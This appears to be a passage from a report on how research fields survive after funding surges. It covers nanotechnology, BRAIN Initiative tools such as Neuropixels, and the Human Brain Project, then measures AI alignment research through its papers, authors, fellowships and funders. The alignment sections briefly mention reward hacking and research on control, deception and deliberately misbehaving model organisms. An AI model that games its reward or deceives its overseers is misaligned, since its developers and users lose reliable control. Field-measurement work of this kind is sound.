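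The evidence that other fields absorbed nanotechnology is that papers shifted into chemistry and materials science, few degrees carry the field's name, and new topics do without the "nano" prefix. The 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, for example, went to the inventors of metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases. The National Science and Technology Council calls them a family of nanomaterials and lists the prize among the highlights of nanotechnology research. But chemists had been making them since the late 1980s, before the NNI existed, and a chemist could describe the whole achievement without mentioning nanotechnology.

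However, nanotechnology may never have been separate from the disciplines said to have absorbed it. Leydesdorff and Zhou found no distinct group of nanotechnology journals in 2004, when funding was still rising, and Gläser and Laudel report that the researchers stayed rooted in their home disciplines. Many of them may have called their work nanotechnology while the name brought in money, then had less need to.

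Nanotechnology still has more than a name, with dozens of journals, a few departments and a national set of laboratories whose fee income is growing. But the laboratories serve a widening range of subjects. Users from geology and earth sciences rose from 2.4% to 5.9% of the total over ten years, and users from the earth sciences, life sciences and medicine together now make up more than a fifth. In 2025, a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that Congress reauthorise the National Nanotechnology Initiative as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure". That would turn a programme for a research field into one that maintains equipment for many fields.

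Partial absorption fits this evidence best. The research has spread through older disciplines that can train and employ its researchers, while nanotechnology's own institutions increasingly provide tools and places to publish. The main uncertainty is how many researchers still see themselves as part of one community. To find out, an evaluator could take everyone who published regularly on nanotechnology around 2010 and check whether their recent papers, and those of their former students, still cite nanotechnology research from outside their own discipline. If the chemists now cite mainly chemists and the physicists mainly physicists, the field has split back into separate disciplines, even if a search for "nano" still finds many papers.

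## Tools for neuroscience after the funding surge

Two large neuroscience programmes set out to supply other researchers with instruments, a role that nanotechnology's shared laboratories took on gradually. The US government's BRAIN Initiative began funding research in 2014, and the European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018) describes the American programme's aim as understanding brain circuits by developing and applying new technologies. Neuroscience was a separate citation community years before either programme began, so its health today does not show that they succeeded. A better test is whether researchers still use the tools and whether anyone can still build new ones.

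### Probes, microscopes and wiring maps

A Neuropixels probe is a sliver of silicon about as thin as a human hair, with hundreds of electrodes along its length. Researchers insert it into an animal's brain to record the electrical pulses of hundreds of neurons at once.

A miniature microscope, or miniscope, weighs about 3 grams, so a mouse can carry one on its head. Researchers make chosen neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow while the animal moves around.

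A wiring map, or connectome, is a dataset. To make one, a team cuts a brain into very thin slices, photographs them with an electron microscope and uses software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, contains nearly 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections.

People can keep using a tool after the community that made it is gone, because using it takes much less knowledge than building it. A biologist who buys a probe doesn't need to know how to design a chip, and a published map is useful to people who have never operated an electron microscope. But tools also need upkeep. A factory has to keep making the probes, a program may stop working when the operating system changes, and somebody has to pay for the server that holds the map.

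### Users and builders

Most people who use a tool work in some other field, such as research on memory or movement, and would switch to another method if the tool disappeared. A tool-building programme has to keep the people who design, repair and improve the tool, and their number can fall while the number of users rises, or the reverse.

Suppose 30 people build and maintain a tool, and 20% of them leave each year. A programme keeps the group at 30 by paying for six recruits a year. When the programme ends, only two people join each year, so the group shrinks towards 2/0.20 = 10, with about 17 left after five years. Over the same period, the number of laboratories using the tool could rise from 400 to 600. A count of users would then show 50% growth, even though the group that could make the next version had lost almost half its members.

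Tool builders are also harder to replace, because universities hire and promote researchers largely for their papers. An engineer who spends a year fixing software for other laboratories may publish nothing. Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, report that BRAIN's team grants paid for staff scientists and data specialists. When the teams' data specialists reviewed their own work, early-career scientists were especially concerned about how to recruit and reward people for work that papers and citations do not capture. Bader and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Chapuis and Winter titled *Neuroscience needs a career path for software engineers*.

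Many developers of neuroscience tools come from other fields. Of the people surveyed at BRAIN's 2022 investigators' meeting, 42% were tool developers, usually with a background in physics or engineering. Like the nanotechnology researchers who stayed rooted in chemistry or physics, they have another field to work in if the funding ends, which is good for them but makes the community of tool developers easier to lose.

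### Signs that a tool is still in use

Tools need some indicators of their own, since a laboratory can use a probe every day without writing a paper with its designers.

| Indicator | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Those that collected data with the tool in the past two years, and how many were new to it | Sales include tools that nobody has taken out of the box |
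| Methods sections | Papers whose authors report using the tool | Authors stop naming a tool once it is routine |
| Software | Recent repairs and releases, and who made them | Downloads accumulate, and a finished program may need few changes |
| Manufacture and sale | Units sold each year, and whether the price covers the cost | Grants may subsidise the maker or the buyers |
| Support staff | Salaried posts for helping users, and who pays for them | Students may do the work unofficially |

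Counting mentions in methods sections requires the full text of papers, because abstracts rarely name equipment. It also helps to separate independent use from use by the tool's makers. If 200 papers in a year report using a probe, perhaps 50 have one of its builders as an author and another 60 acknowledge the programme that paid for its development. The remaining 90 are the best evidence that people would use the tool without the builders or the programme.

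For software, the most informative detail is often who makes the repairs. A program with 5,000 users and one grant-funded maintainer could have no maintainer once that person's contract expires. Repairs by people in other laboratories are a better sign that the software will last, especially if they continue after the original maintainer has left.

If a tool's price covers the cost of making it, the manufacturer can continue without a subsidy, but its buyers may still depend on the original programme. An evaluator can check by asking the manufacturer what share of orders came from laboratories with programme grants.

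### Neuropixels from grant to laboratory

Neuropixels probes were first developed with private money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and Wellcome put about $5.5 million into developing the first widely available version, which its developers described in 2017. It had 960 recording sites, and a researcher could use 384 at a time. Imec, a Belgian research institute for microelectronics, makes the probes, and laboratories outside the original collaboration have been able to buy them since 2018. A version described in 2021 has 5,120 sites on four prongs.

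In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that studies decision-making in mice, published a map of activity across the mouse brain. Twelve laboratories had made 699 probe recordings in 139 mice and collected data from 621,733 neurons. The consortium started with money from Wellcome and the Simons Foundation and later received one of BRAIN's large team grants.

The probe has therefore outlasted its first development grants. It has a manufacturer, a newer version and users who did not help design it. But the mouse map is weak evidence that demand would survive a general loss of funding, because charities and BRAIN paid for the experiments. The builders also needed further grants to design the newer version. To learn whether sales could now sustain the probe, an evaluator would need imec's yearly sales and costs for it, and the number of engineers paid from those sales.

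### The BRAIN Initiative's budget

The figures below cover the NIH's part of BRAIN, which it runs through ten of its institutes. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, the money comes from the institutes' regular budgets, which Congress sets every year, and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed a different amount for each year from 2017 to 2026.

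| Financial year | Regular budget, $ million | Cures Act, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 46 | | 46 |
| 2015 | 85 | | 85 |
| 2016 | 150 | | 150 |
| 2017 | 250 | 10 | 260 |
| 2018 | 314 | 86 | 400 |
| 2019 | 314 | 115 | 429 |
| 2020 | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| 2021 | 460 | 100 | 560 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
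| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The 2026 figures come from the Society for Neuroscience's *February 2026* (2026). The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the 2026 budget buys roughly a fifth less than the same sum did in 2019.

The most important change in BRAIN's funding came in 2023, when the Cures Act payment rose by $298 million and Congress cut the regular budget by $238 million. The total still rose, so it didn't show that temporary money had replaced much of the permanent money. The Cures Act payment fell the next year, as scheduled in the law, but the regular budget stayed at its new low level, and BRAIN lost 41% of its funding. The total fell by $299 million between 2022 and 2025, and the cut to the regular budget accounts for about 80% of that.

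The last Cures Act payment was for 2026. If the regular budget stays at $234 million, BRAIN's total budget will fall another 45% in 2027, to its lowest level since 2016. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million, which would more than replace the lost payment.

In early December 2026, Congress had not settled the matter. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social scientists, reports that the House committee rejected the president's proposal to cut the NIH by more than 10%. The committee's bill would keep the mental health institute's budget flat and raise the neurological institute's by 2.2%. In their summary, House Appropriations Committee Democrats put that increase at $62 million and confirm that the bill contains no direct Cures Act funding. Even if the whole increase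 went to BRAIN, it would replace less than a third of the $195 million.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. A temporary funding measure runs until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such a measure may not protect BRAIN. In 2025, Congress extended most NIH funding at the previous year's level but let the Cures Act money fall (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

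The programme has continued to make grants. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the programme gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for about $1 million a year. BRAIN's earlier large team grants typically paid $2.9 million a year, which left more money for engineers and data specialists. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *BHI Monthly Funding Opportunity Highlights* (2026) also lists BRAIN calls for spreading technology to other laboratories and for distributing reagents that give researchers access to particular types of brain cell. Support for users therefore still relies partly on the programme that paid for the tools.

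BRAIN provides a small part of the money available to the people who use its tools. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) estimates that NIH funding for all neuroscience-related projects rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. BRAIN's $402 million was about 4% of the 2024 figure. A laboratory studying memory can probably find another grant to buy probes, but the engineers who design them have far fewer places to apply for money.

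Papers would not yet show many effects of the cuts. The NIH paid the first three years of many BRAIN awards in advance, so an award made at the peak in 2023 could support work until 2026, and its papers may still be appearing in 2028. Some Cures Act money may also last longer, because it remains available until the NIH has spent it, according to a federal spending record, OpenOMB's *National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke and 1 other account*.

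### Papers and follow-on grants

Bader and colleagues, who were NIH staff, evaluated BRAIN's research on brain circuits, which received about $1 billion over ten years. They compared several kinds of BRAIN grant with 127 ordinary R01 grants in neuroscience. The table gives the median for each kind of grant.

| Type of grant | Papers per grant | Citations per grant | Relative citation score per paper | Citations per $1 million |
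|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large team, five years | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 195 |
| One laboratory or a few investigators, five years | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Computational tools, three years | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Ordinary R01 | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 117 |

The relative citation score adjusts for a paper's subject and year, and a typical paper scores 1. Papers from BRAIN grants mostly scored higher than those from ordinary R01s, and papers from the large teams scored highest.

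The comparison with R01s was added after a reviewer of the first version, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, objected that work good enough to win a grant would probably be cited more than the average paper even without BRAIN. The comparison addresses part of that objection, but R01s are an imperfect match because they include research on diseases and on individual cells, while BRAIN's circuit grants do not focus on any disease.

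The figure of 195 citations per $1 million for large teams also needs checking. The 22 team grants cost $280.7 million, or $12.8 million each on average. At that cost, 669 citations would be about 52 per $1 million, less than half the figure for ordinary R01s. Medians and averages can differ, but this gap is large enough to reverse the conclusion that large teams were the most efficient.

On this measure, the grants for computational tools look unimpressive. Bader and colleagues argue that a tool can have many users without attracting many citations or leading to a new grant. This is plausible, and they offer some evidence from stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programs for analysing films of active neurons were among the most popular. But a star is only a bookmark, and it stays in the count after the user has moved to other software, much as a link stays in a cumulative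 co-authorship network. Star counts therefore do not measure whether people still use a program.

All of this concerns output during the funding period. The evaluation's closest measure of survival is what happened after individual grants. Of the 17 exploratory team grants awarded in 2014–15, 13 led to a later NIH grant on similar work, including about ten that led to a larger BRAIN team grant. At most three, therefore, continued only with NIH money from outside BRAIN. Follow-on funding for the other ten came at least partly from the original programme, whose budget was growing at the time.

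Of BRAIN's small exploratory grants to individual laboratories, 13% led to a larger BRAIN grant and 30% led to a later NIH grant of any kind. So more than half of the projects that received further NIH funding did so without the larger BRAIN grant that the small grants were meant to lead to. This is better evidence that other NIH programmes will fund the work, although all the money still came from one agency. Follow-on grants are also a poor measure of whether a finished tool survives, because it may need only a maintainer.

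Three of the 20 larger team projects had relied on funders outside the NIH before BRAIN supported them, and they may now need a third source of support.

The neurological institute has already created a separate programme of team grants, modelled partly on BRAIN's but funded outside BRAIN's budget. If this programme continues after BRAIN shrinks, neuroscientists will still be able to get money for interdisciplinary work, though not necessarily for building tools.

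The evidence on careers is thinner. Bader and colleagues describe BRAIN's trainees as able to move easily between experiments, theory and engineering. They base this on their own observations of the teams, the career progress of early-career investigators, and surveys linked to BRAIN's meeting. In one survey of 722 registrants, engineering was among the most common fields, at 28%, but people who had already left would not have registered. To find out whether builders have lasting careers, an evaluator would have to list everyone the early grants employed, including technicians and programmers, and record who pays them now.

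### The Human Brain Project and EBRAINS

The Human Brain Project is a clearer test because it has ended. It originally aimed to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. The EU provided more than €400 million over ten years, according to *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, and contributions from the participants and their countries brought the total to about €600 million. The EU paid most of its share in four stages, then funded a successor.

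| Period | EU funding, € million | Average per year, € million |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 – March 2016 | 54 | 22 |
| April 2016 – March 2018 | 89 | 45 |
| April 2018 – March 2020 | 88 | 44 |
| April 2020 – September 2023 | 150 | 43 |
| January 2024 – December 2026 (EBRAINS 2.0) | 38 | 13 |

A further €25 million went to computing facilities during the project.

The project did not produce the simulation it had planned. According to a report carried by Redian News, the project changed direction several times, and one of its members, the cognitive scientist Yves Frégnac, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like". The project left behind mainly EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases, shared data and software for building models.

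EBRAINS said it would use the €38 million grant to develop its tools and services for a wide range of researchers. The non-profit, which coordinates the work, was founded in Brussels while the Human Brain Project was still running. Katrin Amunts, the project's former scientific director, became joint chief executive of EBRAINS in September 2023, the month the project closed. Innovation News Network's *EBRAINS 2.0* reports that the new grant involves 59 institutions in 16 countries.

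The platform, its leadership and many of its connections between institutions have therefore outlasted the project, with more money from the same funder at about 30% of the earlier yearly rate. If the 59 institutions shared the grant equally, each would receive about €215,000 a year, enough for perhaps two or three salaries. That could keep existing services running but would leave little for building new ones.

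EBRAINS has also survived with a narrower purpose. It provides services that researchers can use for their own questions, rather than pursuing the Human Brain Project's ambitious goal of simulating the brain. Heavy use would be evidence that the services are worth paying for, but not that a community is still working toward that goal.

The 59 institutions in the grant are paid to take part, so a better measure of use would be how many people from outside them used an atlas or ran a model in the past year, and how many came back. It is just as important who pays the programmers and support staff after the current grant ends in 2026. If universities or national governments take over their salaries, EBRAINS will depend less on the EU. If another European grant pays them, the platform will continue, but its ability to survive without its original funder will remain untested.

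## AI alignment's authors, venues, courses and citations

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers or users intend. Its main funders are still funding it, so no indicator can yet show whether the field would survive without them. The indicators can show how big the field is now and how much of the work already happens outside the organisations set up to do it.

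The field began as a small community that relied on philanthropy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its ideas to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that AI more capable than people could be catastrophic. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into problems engineers could work on, such as "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers have since spread across companies, government, nonprofits and universities. Geoffrey Irving has worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, served as chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and co-founded a nonprofit, according to *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the announcement of a new journal that he advises. Another adviser, Vince Conitzer, runs a laboratory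 at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Where alignment stops

Researchers have not agreed on a line between alignment and the rest of AI safety. Safety also covers problems such as stopping a criminal from misusing a model that does exactly what its user asks. Some people use "alignment" only for matching an AI's values to human ones. When the new journal's organisers described their plans in *An alignment journal*, a reader objected that the journal's scope was closer to "theoretical AI safety".

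AI safety and AI ethics are divided partly by a disagreement about priorities. Ethics researchers study present harms, such as biased decisions, and ask who is accountable for them. According to Roytburg and Miller, critics of AI safety say that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Those on the engineering side complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Yet both groups want to know why a model gives the answers it does. Ethics researchers usually call this transparency and safety researchers call it interpretability, so a search can assign a paper to one field or the other because of the term its author used.

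Alignment also overlaps with ordinary machine learning. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably improves the product and is arguably alignment research as well.

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of a Georgetown University research centre. ETO's definition, given in *How we define AI safety tools*, includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes most policy research. ETO built a classifier from keyword rules and sample articles labelled by its staff. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

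*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, defines AI safety more narrowly, putting fairness, explainability and factual reliability in separate categories. For the post, a language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, based on its title and abstract.

| Count | Papers searched | Papers found | Share of papers searched |
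|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety only | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety and ethics | The same | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

ETO's 3% is a rough estimate. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI research with a medical use at nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research, so the total for English-language AI research would be about two million articles.

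Even the narrow count depends on which topics an evaluator accepts. Its largest topics are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Another 783 papers cover attacks on models and defences against them, which many people would call security research.

| Topics included | Papers |
|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 |
| Without attacks and defences | 1,545 |
| Also without alignment training | 1,088 |
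| Also without interpretability | 431 |

Few alignment researchers would leave out all of these, so 431 is a minimum. The work counted is largely about how to supervise systems whose output people can't easily check, along with monitoring, tests for dangerous abilities and studies of deception.

The definition also changes who seems to make up the field. In ETO's data, the six largest producers of papers are universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the narrower count, the organisations that led the most papers are MATS (a research fellowship), the Mila institute in Montreal and Google DeepMind. An evaluator using ETO's list could conclude that the field is securely based in universities, even though many of the papers counted are about bias or robustness.

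### Growth outside the dedicated organisations

The narrow count has grown very quickly.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The same model applied the same instructions to every year's papers, so new search terms can't explain the rise. Relabelling could explain some of it, because the model had only titles and abstracts, and authors may have begun to describe familiar work as safety research.

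The post also reports a search of the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a link to at least one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text did, or 16%. About 85% of the increase therefore came from papers with no detected link. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, and its list may omit newer organisations, but neither gap is large enough to change the result.

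This is the most encouraging of the paper counts for a field that might lose its funders, because it suggests that most people who publish safety papers at these conferences don't need a dedicated safety organisation to do the work. It doesn't show that they work on the same problems as researchers at those organisations. The data are public, so an analyst could check whether papers from outside those organisations are mostly on topics close to ordinary machine learning, such as robustness, or also cover the supervision of very capable systems.

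ETO's figures are less useful for tracking change. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, 30% of them (roughly 13,500) with American authors. The next edition covered 2019–2024 and found only 11,829 articles with American authors, although it also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Changes in the data probably explain the lower count, since ETO had improved its records of authors' affiliations. Combining the two editions into one series would therefore show a decline in American research that may never have happened.

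### From 600 researchers to 13,000 authors

Estimates of the number of people in the field differ even more than counts of papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical questions, up from 100. The author listed known organisations and estimated the staff at each. The author acknowledges that the list missed some organisations, and this method also tends to leave out professors and students who work on safety alongside other subjects.

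Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only safety papers, plus 3,792 whose papers mixed safety and ethics. Of the 20,690 safety and ethics authors in their data, only 4,564 had written more than one relevant paper.

If funding fell, the number of full-time researchers, now 600, would drop first, because safety research is their job. The 13,000 or so authors are closer to a pool of possible recruits, and most could go back to other topics without changing employer. An evaluator who counted authors after a cut might see little change even if half the full-time researchers had left.

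### How separate safety and ethics are

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches. A paper with keywords from only one list counted as purely safety or purely ethics, and any other paper counted as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers. They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

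In this network, 83.1% of links join people on the same side, safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their definitions rule that out. Someone with only safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics. Links between the two sides must therefore involve authors who don't work exclusively on either, whom the analysis seems to have placed on one side or the other.

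Their other figures fit this reading. Safety authors have 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors have 68.2% with other ethics authors. These shares imply 36 links between the two groups and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety. Links within the same group are then 177 of 213, or 83.1%, which leaves none for a separate mixed group. So the figure probably describes people who lean the same way, and 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. That 51% may be too high, since a single keyword from the other list is enough to class someone as mixed.

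The separation is still greater than chance would produce. If the same authors had formed links at random, about 51% of the links would have stayed on one side. The actual share is about 32 percentage points higher, which gives the division a modularity of about 0.32. Part of this difference is automatic, because the keywords in a joint paper help decide the label of everyone who wrote it.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connection between safety and ethics authors depends on a few people. They found the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author, then calculated the share of paths that ran through the best-connected authors. For comparison, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, and separately rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links.

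| Shortest paths that run through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1% is about 46 people, so the link between safety and ethics depends on very few authors. But the figures are almost as high when the labels are meaningless. These authors connect nearly everyone in the network, largely regardless of who works on safety and who works on ethics.

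Removing the best-connected authors makes the two sides somewhat more separate. The share of links between authors on the same side rises from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100, and to 90.7% without the top 400. The change is gradual, since 400 people are 9% of the network.

The study didn't examine whether the alignment community itself would stay connected without those authors, or who pays them, which would matter more for judging the field's survival. Its network also keeps every link formed since 2020, so it can't show whether people continue to write together.

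### A conference track and a journal

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a special track on alignment at its conference, one of the largest in AI, in 2025 and 2026 and will run another in February 2027. The 2025 papers filled 586 pages in the proceedings published by AAAI (2025). dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists 106 papers on 979 pages for the 2026 track, about two-thirds more pages than in 2025. But AAAI (2026) reports that the number of papers under review in the main track nearly doubled, so alignment's share of the conference may not have grown.

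Some of the 106 papers have little to do with alignment as defined here. They include a system for diagnosing melanoma, a benchmark for Chinese essay writing and a "shape-realism alignment metric" for three-dimensional models, which uses "alignment" in another sense. The number of papers in the track therefore partly reflects how many researchers find the label useful.

The Alignment Journal, launched in 2026, defines the field much more narrowly. Its editors want results that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They reject benchmark papers without review and are unlikely to consider work on governance or on how people interact with AI. AAAI invites papers on both subjects in its 2027 call and lists new benchmarks among the contributions it values. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT helps to run both venues, so the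 difference probably reflects their purposes more than a dispute between rival groups. An evaluator's description of the field would still depend on which venue they relied on.

A conference track is cheap to run and doesn't depend on alignment's own funders, but the conference can drop it in any year. The journal has eight senior editors and belongs to the field, but philanthropic money pays for its first year. It began by inviting authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too new to show a trend.

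AI ethics has stronger dedicated venues than AI safety. Roytburg and Miller collected 1,473 papers from two conferences on ethics and society, but 130 from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, the nearest equivalent for safety in their data.

### Research that citation databases miss

Much alignment research never reaches a conference or journal. Researchers publish it as preprints, reports on company websites, or posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The new journal's organisers write in a post on its policies, *An alignment journal*, that publishing this way is very fast and that a few papers get close scrutiny, but that most work gets no deep expert review. University scientists also get little credit for reviewing such work.

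The gap is largest for some of the topics most specific to the field. Of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, only nine concern control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Five concern "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. A database search would suggest that hardly anyone works on these topics.

Conference papers could seriously mislead an evaluator after a funding cut, because they mostly record the part of the field closest to ordinary machine learning, which may be the part least likely to suffer. To see the rest, the evaluator would need to archive forum posts and company reports before any cut and apply the same topic rules to them as to papers. The archive would also preserve much of the field's data on itself, since the 2026 paper count, the staff estimate and the largest dataset on former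 fellows are all forum posts.

### Fellows who stay

Short research fellowships are one of the main ways into the field. The largest is MATS, which had about 446 alumni when its co-director appeared on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and roughly 120 received offers. Companies have begun to offer fellowships too, including OpenAI, which is running one from September 2026 to February 2027 with a stipend, computing resources and mentors.

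*Where do AI safety fellows go?* examines 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and reports that about 80% now work in AI safety. Some of them were still on a fellowship. The author judged each case subjectively, with help from AI tools, and calls the result directional. An earlier survey by MATS found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research in 2024, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently.

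Both figures leave out at least half the alumni. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which all the missing alumni had left the field.

| Source | Alumni covered | Still in the field | If nobody else stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where do AI safety fellows go?* | A third to a half | About 80% | 27–40% |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% |

The true figures are surely higher than those in the last column. They are probably lower than 80%, because people who leave a field have less reason to list its fellowships or answer its surveys. MATS acknowledges this bias in its 2025 survey and treats the results as an upper bound.

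The 78% figure is not unusually high either. The survey reached people at most about two and a half years after their fellowship. Early-career scientists in Kwiek and Szymula's study stopped publishing at a rate of 8% a year. If fellows left at the same rate, 81% would remain after two and a half years. The comparison is loose because those scientists had left research altogether, while former fellows may only have changed subject.

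People can also stay in the field without finding a lasting job in it. About 11% of those in the LinkedIn data did another fellowship afterwards, and for the ERA programme the figure was 20%. Someone who moves from fellowship to fellowship counts as retained for as long as somebody funds the next one. If they live on grants, the 29% who were working independently may also have to leave when funding ends. A better measure would be the share of former fellows who, three years later, hold a job that doesn't depend on the fellowship's funders.

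### Doctorates and university posts

None of these counts covers doctoral programmes or faculty posts. The Alignment Journal's board provides limited evidence about faculty posts. At least four of its eight senior editors hold university positions, in subjects such as statistics, electrical engineering and neuroscience. Another senior editor, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, left a permanent post at the University of Melbourne and now leads research at Timaeus, an alignment organisation.

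These researchers are too few to represent the whole field, but they work in departments named after older disciplines, as nanotechnology researchers do. This suggests that a search for degrees or professorships in "alignment" would miss most of the field's researchers. An evaluator could instead start with authors who regularly publish on the field's questions, identify those with doctoral students, and record what the students wrote their theses on and where they went next.

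### A technique that no longer needs the field

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of alignment's best-known methods, has become a standard step in building commercial chatbots. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The journal's announcement credits Paul Christiano with originating the method while at OpenAI.

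Companies use RLHF because it makes their products better, and they would keep using it even if every organisation devoted to alignment closed. Its popularity is therefore good evidence that the field produced something useful, but almost no evidence of whether the field could survive.

Papers on preference training are harder to interpret. Nine of the 106 titles in AAAI's 2026 alignment track mention RLHF or training on preferences. One of these, *AMaPO: Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization*, judging by its title, improves a training method that any chatbot company might want. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, in the same track, concerns whether people can reliably supervise AI systems, which is closer to the field's original worry. If papers like *AMaPO* multiplied while papers on questions like oversight disappeared, the number of "alignment" papers could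 keep rising even though ordinary machine learning had absorbed the technique and researchers had abandoned the questions behind it.

Citations would help separate absorption from growth, but the two conference studies don't include them. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and the 2026 count lists a citation network as future work. ETO reports that safety articles from 2018–2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. These averages show that people use the research, but not who those people are.

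It would be most useful to start with the 804 safety papers from 2026 that have no detected link to a dedicated organisation or funder. If these papers cite recent work by the dedicated organisations much more than expected by chance, the field is probably gaining researchers who don't depend on dedicated funding. If they hardly cite it, they may belong to a separate literature with the same name. The analyst would have to read the reference lists, because a citation database would probably miss many references to forum posts and company reports.

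## Whether alignment research would survive the loss of its main funders

Organisations that specialise in alignment rely heavily on grants, and one philanthropic funder supplies more than half of the grant money. Whether the field could survive without that funder depends on who else funds it and whether a single event could make several funders stop paying at once.

### Who pays

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The charity's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is now by far the largest donor in the field. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security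 and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates what the other donors give.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share in 2026 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 56% |
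| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Three smaller funders | 6 | 30 | 2% |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 | |

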